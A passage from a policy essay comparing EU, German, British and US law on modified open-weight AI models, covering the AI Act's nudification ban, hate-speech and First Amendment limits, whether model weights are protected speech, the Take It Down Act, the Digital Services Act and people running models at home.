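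The reference to technical changes matters for open weights. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers of open models liable for every possible misuse would stifle research and leave the market to large companies. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that the new rules address this by treating anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model as the maker of a new system, who is liable for it. Publishing that system under a free licence is no defence, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

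This ban is a better rule for modifiers than the computing threshold for developers, which almost no hobbyist would reach, but it has gaps. It applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so the maker of a likeness add-on could argue that the add-on isn't a system. The Act also defines supplying a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives away files. The Commission could usefully settle both questions in its draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

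People who make images at home may also be exempt from the ban, because the Act's duties for users do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate could be exempt under the AI Act but still be committing a crime under national law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites. Its staff should be able to investigate companies in Germany, but will find it much harder to identify an anonymous person abroad.

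American law has mostly dealt with the images, not the tools used to make them. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors have used other laws instead. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024 for unfair business practices, and New York State prosecutors have recently seized several domains. These methods work against businesses that run websites but are of little use against someone who posts an add-on under a pseudonym.

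### Racist and sexist text

The US First Amendment stops the government from punishing speech because of the opinion it expresses. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that states can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the court again declined to make an exception for speech that demeans people because of their race or sex. A racist pamphlet is therefore normally legal, whether a person or a model wrote it.

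The exceptions include true threats, defamation and some kinds of harassment, which usually involve an identifiable victim. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. This is hard to apply when a bot writes a threat that its operator hasn't seen. An operator who knew that the model often wrote threats would be easier to convict than one who didn't, so prosecutors could use a warning in the model's description as evidence of that knowledge.

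German law restricts much more speech. Someone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, in a way that could disturb the public peace, faces between three months and five years in prison. Publicly denying the Holocaust can also bring up to five years. A 2008 EU decision requires all member states to punish public incitement to hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent or origin.

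The EU's list omits sex, as do British laws against stirring up hatred. Canada includes it. In Germany, a Cologne appeal court ruled in 2020 that the incitement law can also protect women, because they are a section of the population. But in many countries it is illegal to publish a model's racist abuse and may be legal to publish its sexist abuse.

These laws mostly punish people who publish hateful text or intend to. Someone who generates it and shows nobody has usually not committed a crime, and has not hurt anyone. It is less clear how the laws apply to someone who shares a model that will write such text for others, because the model is a file of numbers and does not obviously incite hatred itself, even if it reliably produces text that does.

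The First Amendment restricts governments but not private companies, so Hugging Face can refuse to host a racist model even if the model is legal. In the United States, refusal by hosts is probably the only practical way to limit the distribution of such a model.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American law against sharing certain models might violate the First Amendment. People who argue that publishing weights is speech rely mainly on cases about computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician the government had stopped from publishing encryption software, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

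Code that is protected as speech can still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. One difficulty for his opponents is that nobody can read billions of weights to learn what their author thinks, the way people can read source code. They can answer that researchers do study weights, and that choosing training data can be a form of expression.

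No American court appears to have ruled directly on whether model weights are protected speech. The nearest decision came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech. The company later settled.

The reason for a restriction would probably matter a great deal to courts. A rule against publishing models that can design weapons is about what the models do, as in *Corley*. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a rule against models that write racist text, because it is about the opinions in the text.

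### The Take It Down Act

Sexual images of real people get much less constitutional protection. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, or to threaten to do so. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor, according to McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*.

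Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) explains that this requirement covers sites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content. Hugging Face and Civitai could both fit that description. If so, they would have to remove a fake nude posted as a sample on a model's page. They would probably not have to remove the model, because a set of weights is not an image, so it could remain available for download even after a victim had every sample deleted.

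The law covers only visual content, so it does not apply to racist text or written sexual stories about real people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has criticised the deadline for encouraging platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking them. The law has no penalty for false requests. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule. According to its *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy*, the subscription site Fanvue was handling requests under both countries' laws by May 2026.

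### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers any content illegal under EU or national law, so it applies to Holocaust denial in Germany as well as to sexual deepfakes. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must provide a way to report such content and act promptly once it knows. The DSA does not require hosts to search everything their users upload.

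Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, according to Nvidia. It probably falls below the threshold, although visitors without accounts also count towards it.

The size threshold leaves out many of the worst sites. In September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 sites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Manipulated sexual images of eight of these members, all women, were still online. For 22, a page showed the member's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification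 tool. The sites were small and often outside the EU, so the DSA's strongest duties did not apply to them.

The figure of 50 includes members for whom the researchers found only leftover search results, so it is not a count of people with fake nudes online. Authorities had seized one of the sites in June, but Google still returned results from it for ten members. Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing such content. They want search engines to drop seized sites automatically, and they want the EU's ban on nudification tools to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

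The Commission is concentrating on the ways people reach these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Hugging Face was not on that list, although the Commission had said in July that it was examining the AI Forensics findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). App stores are a sensible place to start because most users of nudification tools don't know how to install a model themselves.

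### People who run models at home

All these rules become weaker once a person has downloaded a model and disconnected the computer from the internet.

| Rules for | What they can reach | Cost to lawful users | Effect on an anonymous home user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Any model the host can identify, including legal racist ones | High if the host bans whole categories | None once the user has the file |
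| Modifiers | Tools made for an illegal purpose | Low if the law requires that purpose | Small, unless police can identify the person |
| Content | Illegal images and, in some countries, hate speech | Wrongful removals | Usually none until the user shares something |

In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. They say he sent some to a teenager on Instagram, and that police found him after Instagram reported him. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing them remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The judge's ruling concerned generated images that did not depict real children, whom the law protects more strongly.

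Most people who harm others with a modified model have to share what it produces. A racist bot has to post, and someone who wants to humiliate a woman with a fake nude usually shows it to other people. Content laws can apply once the material is shared, even if nobody knows which model produced it. They fail when the person stays anonymous, or when images spread faster than a victim can report them.

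Rules for hosts take effect before most people have downloaded a modified model or add-on. They suit add-ons that generate a real person's likeness much better than uncensored text models, because the text models have far more lawful users.

Criminal offences for modifiers are worth having for the clearest cases, even though police will rarely identify the people responsible. Such offences let prosecutors charge the few modifiers police find, and give hosts a firm reason to delete the tools. An offence based on purpose would not catch many makers of uncensored text models, since most can truthfully say they made a general tool.
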